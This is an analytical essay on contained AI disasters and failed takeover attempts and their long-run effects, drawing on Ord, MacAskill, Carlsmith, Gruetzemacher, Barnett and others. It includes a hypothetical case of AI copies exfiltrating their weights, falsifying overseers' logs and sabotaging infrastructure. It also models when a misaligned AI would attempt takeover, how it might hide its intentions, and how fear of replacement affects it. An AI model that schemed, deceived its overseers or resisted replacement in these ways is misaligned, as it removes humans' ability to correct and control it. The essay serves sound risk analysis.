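# Failed AI takeover attempts and contained AI disasters: how they would change humanity's long-run future

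## Background: contained disasters, trajectories and the open future

In a contained AI disaster, AI causes severe harm, but humans can still recover and choose their own course. One kind is a failed takeover attempt, in which AI systems try to gain lasting control over humanity's future but humans or other AI systems stop them. People who think about the very long run have tended to focus on disasters from which humanity cannot recover. A disaster that humanity survives might still change the centuries after it, but its effects are much harder to predict.

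Suppose that an AI company has several thousand copies of one model working on its research. Training gave the model a goal that no one at the company wanted, and over some months the copies prepare to pursue it without interference. They send their own weights (the numbers that make up the model) to rented computers abroad, falsify the logs that their overseers read, and plant software in power and telephone networks to slow any response. An engineer notices the network traffic. The copies attack early and badly, and governments shut down the data centres one by one, stopping the last outside copy after nineteen days. Forty thousand people have died, most of them in hospitals without electricity, but elections take place the following spring.

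Suppose instead that grid operators on two continents rely on the same AI product to balance supply and demand, and that it has a flaw nobody has found. During a heatwave, a burst of bad sensor data triggers the flaw everywhere at once. Several hundred large transformers burn out, and replacements take most of a year to build. Perhaps ten times as many people die as in the takeover attempt, though the software had no aim beyond running a grid.

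After either event, people still control the courts, the armies and the power stations, and can argue about what to do next. If the engineer in the takeover case had missed the traffic, the copies would have gone on gathering computers, money and human helpers until no one could remove them. There might have been no deaths that month, but the AI systems would have decided what became of humanity from then on, and no later election could have reversed that. So the death toll of an AI disaster is a poor guide to its effect on the long-run future.

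### The basic terms

One history of the field, *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, counts an AI system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, such as a user or a company. A misaligned system is therefore one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The research model in the takeover case fits this definition, but the grid software does not, because it is only malfunctioning.

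A takeover happens when AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. An AI system that controls a computer network for only two weeks has not taken over, and neither has one that people knowingly, even if unwisely, put in charge. Policy documents more often use the broader term "loss of control". Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, grades it from deviation, through bounded loss of control, to strict loss of control. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the 2026 International AI Safety Report says that some consider it implausible and others think it likely enough to worry about.

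A permanent catastrophe is extinction, a successful AI takeover or any other loss from which humanity cannot recover. The philosophical literature mostly calls this an "existential catastrophe", which Nick Bostrom defined to include both human extinction and the drastic and permanent destruction of humanity's potential. An existential catastrophe can therefore happen even if humans survive. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi give an example in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. In their example, a misaligned superintelligence disempowers humanity and creates a nearly worthless future, but conserves *Homo sapiens* much as people have conserved giant pandas.

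A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of permanent catastrophe, that could prompt action against a larger danger. Both imagined disasters qualify, and so might a laboratory test that harmed nobody. An event can be a warning shot even if people ignore it, misread it or fix only the fault that caused it.

### The future as a curve

*Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, proposes a common measure for comparing a bad decade with a bad million years. It plots the value of humanity at each moment against time, so that the total value of the future is the area under the curve. If v(t) is the value per year at time t, and humanity's future ends at time τ, the total is V = ∫₀^τ v(t) dt, or the average value per year multiplied by the number of years. A trajectory change is a lasting difference in how this value unfolds. On the graph, it is the gap between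 the curve humanity would have followed and the one it follows instead, and the area of the gap measures how much the change matters.

The long-run harm of a disaster depends heavily on how long its effects last. Ord notes that a typical species lasts about a million years and that the Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion more. We can take the shorter figure and assume, for simplicity, that every future year would be worth as much as this one. If an AI disaster halves the value of each year for ten years, after which value returns to where it would have been, the loss is five years' worth of value out of a million. If the disaster instead makes every later year 1% worse, perhaps because governments adopted bad institutions in a panic and never got rid of them, the loss is 10,000 years' worth. The second loss is two thousand times as large, although someone living through the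 first months would hardly be able to tell the two cases apart.

This arithmetic depends on assumptions that not everyone will accept. It requires that value can be at least roughly added up, and that each portion of it belongs to a particular time. Many moral theories meet these conditions, but the view that what counts is the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live does not. Ord also does not discount value merely because it comes later. If later value were discounted steeply, the ten bad years would outweigh the rest. The graph also leaves out parts of morality that do not concern value, such as unbreakable rules.

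Extinction is easy to draw as a trajectory, since the curve drops to zero and stays there. A successful takeover is harder to draw because, as MacAskill points out in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), AI systems that disempowered or even killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of their own. Calling takeover bad for the long run therefore means judging that their civilisation would be worse than a human one. He thinks something similar holds for extinction. If most other mammals survived, he puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation on Earth at more than 50%, and even if none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would one day settle this part of the cosmos. If he is right, both kinds of permanent catastrophe mainly change who shapes the future. How bad that enormous change would be depends on how the replacement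 civilisation compares with a human one, which nobody can judge with much confidence.

### Lock-in and the spread of possible futures

Each curve on Ord's graph is one way things might turn out. Nobody knows which one humanity is on, though some are more probable than others. A disaster can change these probabilities. It can also remove some curves altogether, which is what the idea of lock-in is meant to describe.

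In ordinary speech, a locked-in society is one that has entered a state it cannot leave. MacAskill finds this too narrow, because it leaves out rulers who could change course at any time and simply never will. He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, from their report *AGI and Lock-in* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can). On their definition, some feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if two conditions hold:

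- before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run;
- after it, the uncertainty is significantly smaller, and far fewer possibilities keep a non-trivial probability.

The definition concerns what one could reasonably predict, so things can keep changing after a lock-in. In MacAskill's example, the United States and China compete to become the dominant world power after someone builds superintelligent AI that does what its makers want. The winner's form of government might change many times over the following millennia, but the victory could still count as a lock-in if it sharply narrowed what was likely to happen in the end.

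As MacAskill also notes, the definition has no sharp threshold, since nothing fixes how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a fall is "significant". He therefore treats lock-in as a strong form of persistent path-dependence. An effect is persistently path-dependent if it could easily have gone otherwise, lasts for a meaningful part of civilisation's lifetime and predictably changes how good one should expect the future to be. An AI disaster might have such effects without locking anything in.

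An event can settle some things and leave others open. Once the last rogue copy in the takeover case stops running, the number of people killed is fixed, but whether democracies or dictatorships will govern in a thousand years may be almost as uncertain as it was a month earlier. Conversely, a treaty that gives one government permanent control of all military AI could lock in a great deal about the future without hurting anyone on the day it is signed.

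Long-run variance is the spread of values that the future might still have, given what is known at a particular time. The future is like a ball rolling over high ground surrounded by valleys, some good and some terrible. While the ball stays high, it can still reach many valleys, so the variance is large. Once it drops into one, the variance is small, whether that valley is good or bad. A successful takeover pushes the ball over the edge. A contained disaster makes some valleys more likely than before but leaves the ball on high ground. The ball may then be rolling towards an edge, so the worst consequence of a disaster can come after the disaster is over.

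The image comes from MacAskill, who uses it to argue that past upheavals are no evidence that upheaval will continue forever. He expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of things other than human extinction or AI takeover.

### The hinge of history

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history", the most dangerous and decisive period that humanity will face. The hinge of history hypothesis says that the present is among the most influential times ever, past or future. Parfit gave little argument for it. MacAskill (2020) tried to make the hypothesis precise in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, which measures a time's influence by how much good a person could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources then rather than investing them for later.

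He found two outlooks that might lead someone to the hypothesis. One is that humanity is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet wise enough, or spread across enough planets, to be safe. The other is that people will soon invent a technology that lets whoever is in power keep their values in force indefinitely. Advanced AI is the usual candidate, chiefly because of the work of Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. They describe an AI system that improves its own intelligence, uses the gain to improve itself further, and within days or weeks may surpass all of humanity combined. From then on, the AI's goals determine what happens if people have failed to align it, and people's own preferences determine it if they have succeeded.

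The argument does not strictly require such a sudden leap. The AI transition is the period in which most work and capability shift from humans to AI. Even a gradual transition would raise questions that people might answer only once. In the Forethought paper, MacAskill and Assadi mention a permanent world government, the legal rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. AI may also enable the winners to make their answers last.

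MacAskill concluded in 2020 that the hinge hypothesis was quite unlikely to be true. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the prior probability that someone alive today is among the million most influential people is one in a million trillion. He added that influence has grown with knowledge, so later generations should have even more of it. Andreas Mogensen (2022) replied in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that the calculation assumes a vast future, which Parfit thought was in doubt. When N, the number of people to come, is uncertain, the probability depends on the average of 1/N over the possibilities, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the average of N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation, some 7.7 billion people, is the last. That possibility alone makes the probability of being among the top million about 1 in 77,000, some thirteen orders of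 magnitude above MacAskill's figure. Mogensen also observed that MacAskill mostly compares the present with the past and offers little evidence that influence had been rising before.

Mogensen seems to have the better argument about the starting odds, though that does not make the hypothesis true. A contained AI disaster could matter a great deal even if the hypothesis is false, as long as this century is unusually influential. Even in 2020, MacAskill acknowledged strong arguments that it might be.

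### Does surviving settle anything?

If much of the future gets decided during the AI transition, a failed takeover attempt would probably happen partway through it. The companies and governments that built the rogue system, or their rivals, may then build another. People might be better prepared for it, having seen the danger and beaten it once, but the damage from the first attempt might last. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill lists failed takeover attempts by misaligned AI among the catastrophes short of extinction that could worsen the long-run future, because they might destroy existing democracies or leave behind a less trusting and less cooperative culture.

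The claim to test is that a contained AI disaster shifts the odds between good and bad futures without settling which one happens, whereas extinction or a successful takeover settles most of it. Part of this is true by definition, since a disaster after which humans could no longer choose their course would not be a contained one. The rest depends on evidence and judgement: how far the odds move, in which direction, for how long, and whether the response closes off futures that the disaster left open. An emergency government that never gives up its powers would be a difficult case for the claim, because it could close off such futures even though the disaster was contained.

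The first question is whether the disaster is really contained, since a takeover attempt that looks beaten may not be. The second is how likely it is that a failed attempt would come before a successful one. The third is how the disaster would affect governance, where the historical record and the AI agent break-ins of 2026 offer some evidence, followed by the pace of AI development, and then values and political power. The fourth is how long these effects would last and how much of the long-run future would stay open. Only then can one judge whether the disaster has, on balance, made a good future more or less likely.

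## Telling a contained disaster from a permanent one

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This definition covers both contained and permanent disasters, because people can still choose their future if regaining control is extremely costly, but not if it is impossible.

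Other definitions are less clear about whether a loss of control is permanent. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves open whether people can regain control, while the 2025 edition of the safety report implied that there was no clear way to regain it. On their own Apollo Research scale, they placed twelve scenarios on axes of severity and persistence, but used the same estimate of economic damage for both. The scale therefore cannot separate a ruinous loss that people can repair from a less costly one that is permanent.

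### Gruetzemacher's taxonomy

The top level of Gruetzemacher's taxonomy in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) covers cases where regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". If it is impossible, only earlier preparation could have helped. Such cases need not end in extinction, but he expects the outcome to last indefinitely. If regaining control is extremely costly, people can still stop the harm, remove the threat and rebuild.

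He divides the extremely costly cases by cause. In an adversarial case, an AI system deliberately works against human control, as the research model does in the takeover example. In an accidental case, people lose control even though no system is working against them, perhaps because many AI systems interact faster than people can follow. An accident tends to stop once people separate the systems that feed it, so automatic cut-outs suit it, like those that halt trading when a stock market plunges. An adversary adapts, so he recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity, each kept in force until people verify that the threat is gone. The grid failure is an accident, but it may not be a loss of control, since the operators could have switched the software off at any time. His taxonomy therefore leaves out some contained AI disasters.

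Three severity classes apply to both kinds of case. They depend on how much infrastructure people must give up to stop the incident:

- Class 0 calls for no serious restriction on critical infrastructure, and disrupts one facility at most.
- Class 1 calls for serious restrictions, for instance on data centres or networks.
- Class 2 calls for a widespread emergency shutdown, including electricity, which could harm billions of people.

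The takeover example belongs in Class 1. Gruetzemacher's rule of thumb is to use a given class of response only once an incident's damage is about as large as the damage the response would do. The classes therefore measure how much damage stopping an incident would do, and humanity may recover even from a Class 2 incident. Better security and sturdier infrastructure, put in place beforehand, could also make an otherwise unstoppable incident possible to stop, though only with extreme damage.

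### Three permanent endings

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) traces how AI failures might spread and what might stop them. It distinguishes three permanent endings: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over where civilisation goes. A contained disaster has to avoid all three, so regaining control of AI is not enough if society never recovers.

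They express this as a probability. Let p be the chance of a civilisation-scale AI catastrophe, and Q the chance, once it has happened, of avoiding all three endings. The chance of a catastrophe that ends permanently is then p(1 − Q). The total chance of a permanent ending also includes the chance of reaching one without such a catastrophe. They give no estimates, so the following numbers are invented. If the chances of avoiding extinction, collapse and disempowerment are 95%, 90% and 80%, Q could be anywhere from 65% to 80%, depending on how far the three endings share causes. Q can also fall when safety work reduces the overall danger. Suppose that safety work cuts p from 10% to 3%, mostly by preventing the milder catastrophes. Q might drop from 90% to 80%, yet the chance of a permanent catastrophe would fall from 1% to 0.6%.

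Nobody will know Q on the morning after a disaster. Four more concrete questions can stand in for it.

### Can people still decide together?

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals, change them when circumstances change, and reliably achieve them. Humans can lose control in this sense without any AI gaining it. For example, a deadlocked government and a patient in a coma set no goals, but both may recover.

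If a takeover attempt cuts communications and a parliament cannot sit for six weeks, the parliament loses control temporarily. A parliament that sits throughout is worse off if AI systems decide what its members learn, draft every law and run the ministries, and no vote can change the arrangement. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that people need not supervise every action, but they must be able to challenge important decisions and revise the rules under which AI operates. It also matters who can do this, since a ruler who never gives up emergency powers may be in full control while everyone else has lost it.

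### Is the AI threat gone or only dormant?

An AI system that can no longer act freely may still exist, so Gruetzemacher treats containing a threat and neutralising it as separate steps. If people lift their restrictions after containing the threat but before neutralising it, they face roughly the same danger as before.

Engineers can find the flaw that caused the grid failure, repair it and test the repair. After the takeover attempt, officials would know only that they had stopped every copy of the AI they had found. They would also have to deal with the software that the copies had planted in power and telephone networks, because switching off the AI would not undo what it had already done.

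### Can infrastructure and population recover?

Even billions of deaths would not amount to extinction, and recovery would not require recreating today's institutions. Whether the disaster is permanent depends on whether the survivors can regain enough capacity for a viable civilisation. They would also have to repair any damage caused by the response, which in a Class 2 case could exceed the damage done by the AI.

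In the grid example, the people who know how to build new transformers are still alive. Recovery would be much harder if AI had balanced supply and demand for a generation and nobody remembered how. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a mathematical model of human dependence on AI, implies that a society that has fully handed over a skill to AI cannot get it back through policy alone if the AI disappears. In the model, doing a fifth of all tasks without AI preserves 92% more human capability than the baseline when AI is highly capable. That figure comes from equations rather than observations of a real society, but the direction is plausible.

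Preparation can also help after a much deeper collapse. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models recovery with two numbers, the fraction of a civilisation that comes back and the delay before it does, and argues that people can improve both in advance. The Svalbard seed vault, with more than a million samples, is one such preparation. Stores of essential knowledge would be another, though survivors would have to find and understand them.

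### Has the power to restrain AI survived?

A society might pass the other tests and still be unable to stop the next dangerous system. *The Closing Window* (2026), by Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how governments could lose this power. He considers restraint still an option if major governments could impose sufficient limits once they decided that further development was too dangerous.

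His account assumes that governments would do so by banning training runs above a certain amount of computing, gathering AI chips into monitored data centres, tracking new chips, restricting research that would undermine the ban, and inspecting one another. He finds fifteen ways this could fail and sorts them into four groups.

| Group | What goes wrong | How hard it is to reverse |
|---|---|---|
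| Hardware | Governments lose track of existing chips or new production, or someone defeats the monitoring | Difficult, though monitoring failures are reversible |
| Limits on training | Developers spread training over many small sites, need less computing or find new methods, or restrictions on research fail | Almost impossible for efficiency gains and new methods, difficult for the rest |
| Dangerous models | Someone trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model, or releases one that can run without humans | Almost impossible |
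| Politics | Society depends on AI, companies gain influence, states refuse inspection or will not enforce the rules, or the balance of power shifts | Difficult for dependence and shifts in power, reversible for the rest |

A failed takeover attempt would make AI harder to restrain, because it proves that someone has already trained a catastrophically dangerous model. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it, so governments would have to watch far more places. Deleting the model would not fully reassure anyone, because ordinary training leaves many copies on many machines and no government can prove to its rivals that it has destroyed them all. Most of the failures that Barnett rates as reversible are political, so a disaster could make governments willing to restrain AI after they have lost some of their ability to do so.

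Governments may also lose the ability to prevent dangerous AI training without noticing. Barnett reports estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls 3- to 60-fold each year. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today. At the slow rate, about 400 would be enough in five years, and at the fast rate, a single chip would be enough within three. At some point, an unmonitored cluster would be large enough to train the model, with no visible sign that this had changed. Barnett adds that no one knows how many untracked chips are too many, how to predict what a model will be able to do before training it, or how to measure whether it could drive AI research by itself. He concludes that governments should act early.

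His argument is strongest for governments that want near-certainty. Those content with looser rules, such as legal liability for AI companies, have less to lose from untracked chips. Losing the power to restrain AI removes one of the most important choices a recovering society would want, but it is not itself a permanent catastrophe, since the next systems might turn out to be safe.

Some of the four answers matter more than others. If people can never again decide together, or can never rebuild, the catastrophe is permanent whatever the other answers are. If the threat may be dormant, the disaster is contained only provisionally. If the power of restraint is gone, this disaster may still be contained, but people may fail to contain the next one.

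### Hard cases

Suppose humans defeat a takeover attempt but some copies of the AI survive in hiding. Gruetzemacher thinks recovery can begin while the threat is contained but not eliminated, though it will be slower and more painful. The surest protection is to keep the restrictions permanently or replace the affected equipment, but he doubts anyone would do this unless the damage had been close to existential. The disaster remains contained as long as the restrictions work and people can sustain them. The threat might shrink over time if the defenders' own AI systems improve while the hidden copies don't.

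A misaligned AI might seize only one country. This is not yet a takeover in the sense used here, because the rest of humanity can still choose its course, but its importance depends heavily on which country is seized. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers whether the leader in AI could come to dominate through economic growth, without attacking anyone. As an illustration, if a country with a fifth of world output grew by 30% a year while the others grew by 3%, it would produce more than the rest combined within about six years. The analysis sets aside whether other countries would intervene by force, which they would have much more reason to do if an AI had seized the leader. The loss of a leading AI power might therefore be containable for only a few years, whereas the loss of a small country without data centres could stay local.

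Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a very long collapse can still be recoverable, and that failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery will never happen. If civilisation came back after 300 years, and humanity lasted the million years of a typical species, the collapse would have taken up 0.03% of the future. It would be a contained disaster, even though the people who lived through it would have had no reason to call it one. Whether the new civilisation would be as good as the old one is a separate question.

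A slow loss of human influence is the hardest case to classify because it has no clear end after which to apply the test. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve people partly because they need people's work. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to serve its citizens. People might grow richer throughout, which would hide the change, and the loss could become "effectively irreversible" without any AI system rebelling. Gruetzemacher instead classes the same process among accidents after which regaining control is extremely difficult but still possible.

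*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) offers a way to reconcile them. It proposes that ordinary institutions can rebuild human expertise up to some threshold, after which rebuilding costs so much that no institution would rationally choose it. The paper doesn't specify where the threshold lies. It also warns that formal channels for objecting to AI decisions can make further delegation look legitimate, so having an appeals office proves little. Better evidence would be a recent case in which people overruled an AI system on something important and their decision stood.

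### Two ways to misjudge

People may call a disaster contained too early. Once the power is back and an election has taken place, there is pressure to lift expensive restrictions before anyone has established that the threat is gone. Visible recovery can also hide a weaker society, so disruptions that each look contained can add up to a permanent disaster. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes how a series of smaller AI disruptions could wear down resilience until one more trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse.

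The opposite mistake is to call a recoverable loss permanent. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both make this mistake, because their scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that might slow or reverse it, such as organised resistance. He is right that these trends could be slowed or reversed, but he does not show that resistance would succeed, and it would probably have less leverage once states no longer needed human labour.

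Believing that a disaster is permanent can also help make it permanent. Jedlička cites sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. People convinced that AI had already won might stop maintaining the institutions that could help them recover. A government that believed the same might cause a catastrophe by ordering a Class 2 shutdown to prevent one that was not coming.

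## Estimating the chance that a failed attempt comes before a successful one

Humanity can recover from a failed takeover attempt only if the failure comes before another attempt succeeds. A misaligned AI that waited until it was sure of winning would give people no such chance. The odds of a failure coming first therefore depend on when such a system would act and how many others might act sooner, as well as on how dangerous AI is overall.

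### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains one of the most detailed estimates of the danger. Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, split one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. He gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, so multiplying the probabilities up to any premise gives the chance that it and all the earlier ones are true.

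| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at a reasonable cost, AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and beat the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
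| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and collectively do more than $1 trillion of damage, in 2021 dollars | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The probability of power-seeking that does a trillion dollars of damage was thus about 13.5%. Under premise 5, this splits into 5.4% for cases in which humanity permanently loses its power and 8.1% for cases in which it does not. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and somewhat more than the cost of Chernobyl, but only a sixteenth of one estimate of Covid-19's cost to the United States.

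The 8.1% covers much more than failed takeover attempts. The trillion dollars is a total, so a thousand unconnected thefts of a billion dollars each would reach it, even if none of the AI systems pursued anything beyond the money. Some of the cases it covers would also not be contained. Carlsmith imagines an AI with so many hidden copies that people could remove it only by shutting down the internet, so they decide to share power with it instead. He doubts this arrangement would be stable. The 8.1% would also include a struggle still going on in 2070, whoever later won.

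The figure is too narrow in other ways. It leaves out any takeover attempt that people stop before the damage reaches a trillion dollars, which probably includes the best-handled ones. It also leaves out accidents such as the grid failure, in which the software was not trying to take control.

The premises leave the order of events open as well. Carlsmith thinks AI systems may fail in increasingly severe ways, such as stealing money, manipulating people on a large scale or seizing infrastructure, and that people may contain each failure for a while. If a later attempt succeeded, the whole history would count towards the 5.4%. The chance that a failed attempt comes first is therefore an unknown part of the 8.1% plus an unknown part of the 5.4%, plus the chance of smaller attempts that the premises don't cover.

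These estimates date from 2021. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall figure from about 5% to more than 10%, but he gave no new numbers for the premises. The effect on the contained cases depends on which premises he would change. With 10% as the new total, the chance of a failure that stops short of disempowerment would rise from 8.1% to about 16% if the whole increase came from the first four premises. If it all came from premise 5, that chance would fall to about 3%, so someone can double their estimate of takeover risk and still expect fewer failures beforehand.

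A reader who now takes the first two premises for granted and keeps Carlsmith's other numbers gets a 26% chance of trillion-dollar damage, made up of a 15.6% chance of damage that stops short of disempowerment and a 10.4% chance of damage that reaches it. Carlsmith never meant the numbers to be relied on heavily. With his low and high guesses, the overall result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a post from late 2025, he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building destroys humanity's entire future. That estimate covers more than power-seeking and has no end date, so it does not directly update the 2021 total.

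### When an attempt is worth the risk

Whether an attempt fails depends partly on how likely success must be before the AI will try. Premise 5 leaves this out by treating failure as outside the AI's control.

Suppose a misaligned AI can either try to take over now or go on working as usual. Let S be how much it values success, F how much it values the outcome of a failed attempt, and W how much it values waiting. If its chance of success is p, an attempt is worth pS + (1 − p)F on average. That exceeds W when

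p > (W − F) / (S − F).

If S = 100, F = 0 and W = 10, the threshold is 10%. An AI that judges its chances correctly and acts as soon as they pass 10% will fail nine times out of ten. If it expects its developer to replace it soon, waiting may be worth only 1, and the threshold drops to 1%. At that point, 99 of every 100 attempts would fail.

| The AI's situation | S | F | W | Threshold | Failures among attempts at the threshold |
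|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets a little of what it wants by waiting | 100 | 0 | 10 | 10% | 90% |
| Expects replacement soon | 100 | 0 | 1 | 1% | 99% |
| Gets most of what it wants by waiting | 100 | 0 | 80 | 80% | 20% |
| Strongly dislikes what would follow a failure | 100 | −100 | 10 | 55% | 45% |

The rule compresses a framework that Carlsmith set out in a later essay. His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. Whether she tries depends on how much she likes her present job, how much she wants the money if she must spend the rest of her life on the run, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. In the formula, her contentment with the job is W and her fear of getting caught lowers F. Her desire for the money raises S, and her scruples reduce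 it. (Scruples can lower F too, since a thief who fails has still had to lie.)

W is hard to estimate because an AI that waits can try again later. Suppose an AI expects its chance of success to reach 90% within a year, with a 20% chance that its developer replaces it first. If replacement is worth nothing to it, waiting gives it a 72% chance of success (0.8 × 90%), and it will hold back unless its chance today is higher than that. If it thinks replacement is 95% likely, waiting gives it only a 4.5% chance, and it will act now if its chance today is any higher. An AI's willingness to wait therefore depends a good deal on how likely it thinks it is to be replaced. Companies that retire their models every few months may be making early, failed attempts more likely and late, successful ones less likely.

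Giving an AI more of what it wants raises W and should prevent many takeover attempts, but mostly those that were likely to fail. An AI that waits until its chance of success reaches 80% will usually succeed when it tries. If a world has seen no failed attempts, its AI systems might be safe, or they might be contented systems whose chances have not yet reached the threshold.

A sudden jump in capability can make an early failure less likely by skipping the range in which an AI would try and probably fail. Suppose an AI will attempt a takeover once its chance of success reaches 10%. If that chance rises gradually from 2% to 4% to 11%, the AI acts at 11% and will probably fail. If the chance goes from 4% to 95% in a single step, perhaps because the AI has rapidly improved itself, the same AI with the same goals acts at 95% and fails only one time in twenty. An AI with a 1% threshold would have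 tried at 2%, before the jump, so insecure systems could still fail first even where progress is very uneven.

Carlsmith makes a related point about an AI with what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take over the world. Almost any wish for more power would be enough to make such an AI attempt a takeover, because it is almost certain to win and so hardly needs to consider how bad failure would be. Its scruples also matter less, since it has many routes to power and can probably find one they allow.

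The rule applies only to systems that choose by comparing long-range plans. Under Carlsmith's conditions, an AI must follow through on its plans, consider seizing power among its options, and care about results far enough ahead for power to be useful. An AI that cares only about finishing a coding task in the next ten minutes has little use for seizing power. A low threshold also doesn't mean that many attempts will happen, since a system with a one-in-a-million chance of success would fall below even a 1% threshold.

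A run of failed takeover attempts would not be reassuring in itself. If seven AI systems each made an independent attempt with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 52%.

### Kokotajlo and Shah on whether failures come first

Some people expect AIs to bungle their early takeover attempts, which would make later ones easier to prevent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, disagrees, though he thinks it would be good news if true. He debated this with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

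Kokotajlo distinguishes three abilities an AI could have: taking over the world, deceiving people, and knowing whether it can take over yet. Even if all three improve smoothly, an AI that learns to deceive and to judge its own strength before it can take over will hide its intentions until it is likely to win. He compares humanity to a ship's captain who suspects that the crew may mutiny. The sailors have good reason to keep quiet until enough of them have turned against him. The first open mutiny may well succeed, even though discontent grew gradually and no sailor suddenly became more cunning.

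Shah grants the main claim. He agrees that humanity may never see an AI try and fail to take over before one tries and succeeds. He doubts that this matters much for predicting the future, because he expects smaller incidents to make people much more careful anyway. Pressed for numbers, he gave rough probabilities for incidents of rising severity. They assume gradual progress, and that AI systems capable of deliberately doing each kind of harm are already doing a significant amount of work before anyone has solved the problem in practice:

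- 95% for a minor deception that does some damage, such as a cleaning robot that sweeps dust under the rug knowing its owner would object;
- 90% for something comparable to a crime, such as an AI that embezzles from the company it runs;
- 60% for a major incident, such as an AI that blows up a building and hides the plan from its own designers;
- 20% for an attempt to take over the world that fails.

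He was unsure of the last figure. He thought such an attempt unlikely but didn't want to give an extreme number for something so hard to predict. He also left out attempts that other AI systems defeat, because he thought humans would already have lost meaningful control by then. Those attempts can still count as failed takeovers if people can choose their own course afterward, so 20% is somewhat low as an estimate of failed attempts in general.

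By the end, Kokotajlo and Shah disagreed less about AI than about how people would react to incidents. Kokotajlo expects lesser incidents to increase caution only moderately, and a large increase to follow only a real takeover attempt. Shah expects a large increase from lesser incidents and a still larger one from a takeover attempt. The AI agent break-ins of 2026 are the obvious test of these predictions. Shah's doubt about relevance is reasonable for predicting whether humanity gets a warning at all. It is less convincing for the long-run future, because a failed takeover attempt can leave behind ruined infrastructure and emergency governments, unlike a lesser incident such as a chatbot embezzling money.

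The mutiny comparison also assumes the crew can safely wait. If the sailors know the captain will dismiss them all at the next port, they have a reason to act tonight with whatever support they have. W is low in this situation too, and this is the weakest point in Kokotajlo's argument.

### Flawed AI systems may act too soon

Kokotajlo's argument concerns one competent schemer. But if there are many schemers, the most overconfident one makes the first attempt, almost regardless of the others' judgement.

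Suppose that a hundred AI systems are each secretly preparing to take over, and that each needs ten years of preparation for a good chance of success. Each separately estimates the time required, and the estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of two years. The lowest of the hundred estimates will typically be about five years, so the first attack comes when preparations are about half complete. With only three systems, the lowest estimate is typically a little over eight years.

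Real systems could be worse judges than this for several reasons. Nobody can practise taking over the world, and the outcome depends on how billions of people react. Highly intelligent people hold foolish beliefs outside their own fields, and an AI that excels at mathematics might misjudge politics just as badly. Weaker models are also built and replaced earlier, so the systems with the poorest judgement may have the strongest reason to hurry. An early attack could then alert everyone and spoil the plans of better-prepared systems.

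The argument assumes that the systems' errors are independent, which is doubtful. A hundred copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake, so their estimates count as something closer to a single estimate. The argument is also weak if one system improves so fast that no rival has time to fail first, or if the systems are cautious enough to wait until they are nearly certain of success. But every system would have to be that cautious, because a single one that wasn't could still try too early and fail.

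Carlsmith's view is between these positions. He expects weaker systems to misbehave where people can catch them, which would provide a good number of warnings before any trillion-dollar failure. He also expects warnings to become rarer as AI systems grow more strategic, whether or not they become safer, because a better strategist can predict which attempts people would detect. Training can make this worse, since penalising an AI for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies its trainers would notice.

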